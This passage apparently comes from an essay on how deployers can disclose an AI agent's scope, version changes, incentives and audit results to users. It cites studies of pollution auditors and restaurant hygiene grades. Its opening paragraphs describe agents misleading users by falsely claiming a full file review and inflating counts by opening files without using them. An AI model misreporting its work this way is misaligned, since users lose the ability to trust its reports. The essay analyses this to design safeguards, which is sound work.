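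If every silence became an admission, the share of runs that misled the user would fall from 54.6% to 35.9%. If every silence became a false claim, the share would stay at 54.6%, but only 37% of claims of a full review would be true. The false claims would also reassure careful users whom silence might have made suspicious.

The software that runs the agent can avoid this by filling in the figures from the log, for example "opened 80 of 100 files and displayed 62% of the lines". The agent then can't misstate the figures, though it could inflate them by opening files without using them. A developer could also inflate them by building lenient counting rules into the software.

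Counting works for a task with a fixed list of items. A task like "find out whether this market is worth entering" has no such list, so the software can report which searches the agent ran but not which ones it should have run.

The user sees a scope statement at the right time, before she accepts the result, but it is unknown whether it would change what she does. A count such as "80 of 100 files" is easier to act on than a confidence score because it shows exactly how much remains to be done. But people checked less when they saw a clear diagram of an answer's uncertainty, and a precise count might have the same effect, even when the agent has read every file badly.

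### Version changes and declared incentives

A user who relies on an agent's track record needs to know when it stops applying. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 of 100 tasks, then fails two of the next three. If she thinks it is the same agent, her estimate of its success rate falls only to 93%. If she knows that the developer has just replaced the model, she might count the old record as ten results instead of 100, and her estimate falls to 81%. If she stops using the agent when her estimate drops below 85%, she would stop only if she had been told about the replacement.

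Users can't tell from a bare notice that an agent has changed whether it got better or worse. For example, the pages Claude Opus 4.6 cited supported its claims less often than Opus 4.5's did, but users couldn't have known that from the version number. The most useful notice would repeat the measured success rates for the old and new versions side by side. It should also appear only when results change noticeably. Developers update some products every few weeks, and the European Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people stop seeing notices that appear too often.

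A developer could change a model without telling anyone, and a signed agent card wouldn't reveal the change. Outsiders can catch large changes by giving the agent the same tasks every week, which a business customer could do more easily than someone who needs the agent for only one job.

A notice about incentives can appear beside a recommendation, but it is weak protection. The user can learn from it which way to adjust but not how far, and the coin experiment suggests that she will adjust too little. A commission is also easier to describe than a developer's general interest in having people depend on its product. Changing the incentive would protect the user better. If the developer has to pay when the agent fails, as in the guarantee described earlier, she doesn't have to work out how much to discount the agent's advice.

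### Independent audits

An auditor could verify the other disclosures by checking, for example, whether the success rates are real, whether the software counts opened files correctly and whether the developer announced every new version. Few agents had this kind of outside check at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three of the 30 agents they studied and no information about it for 23.

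Who pays an auditor affects how accurate the audit is. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

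AI developers that hire their own testers are like the factories under the old system. Their testers may be honest, but an audit would be better evidence if someone else chose the tester and spot-checked the work. This would also avoid the problem with website seals, which dubious sites were especially eager to get.

Users also have to see an audit's results. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades from official inspections at the entrance. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that customers became more responsive to hygiene and that restaurants' inspection scores improved. It also found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell, but Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader's *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) attributes the fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised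 admissions in the region before grading began.

Agents are harder to grade than restaurants. A restaurant's inspection grade applies to the kitchen that will cook the customer's meal, but an agent's user may run a newer model than the auditor tested, with different tools, on a kind of task the auditor never tried. An auditor's grade for an agent would need to name the version and the tasks it covers, and the product would have to stop displaying the grade when the user's version or task didn't match.
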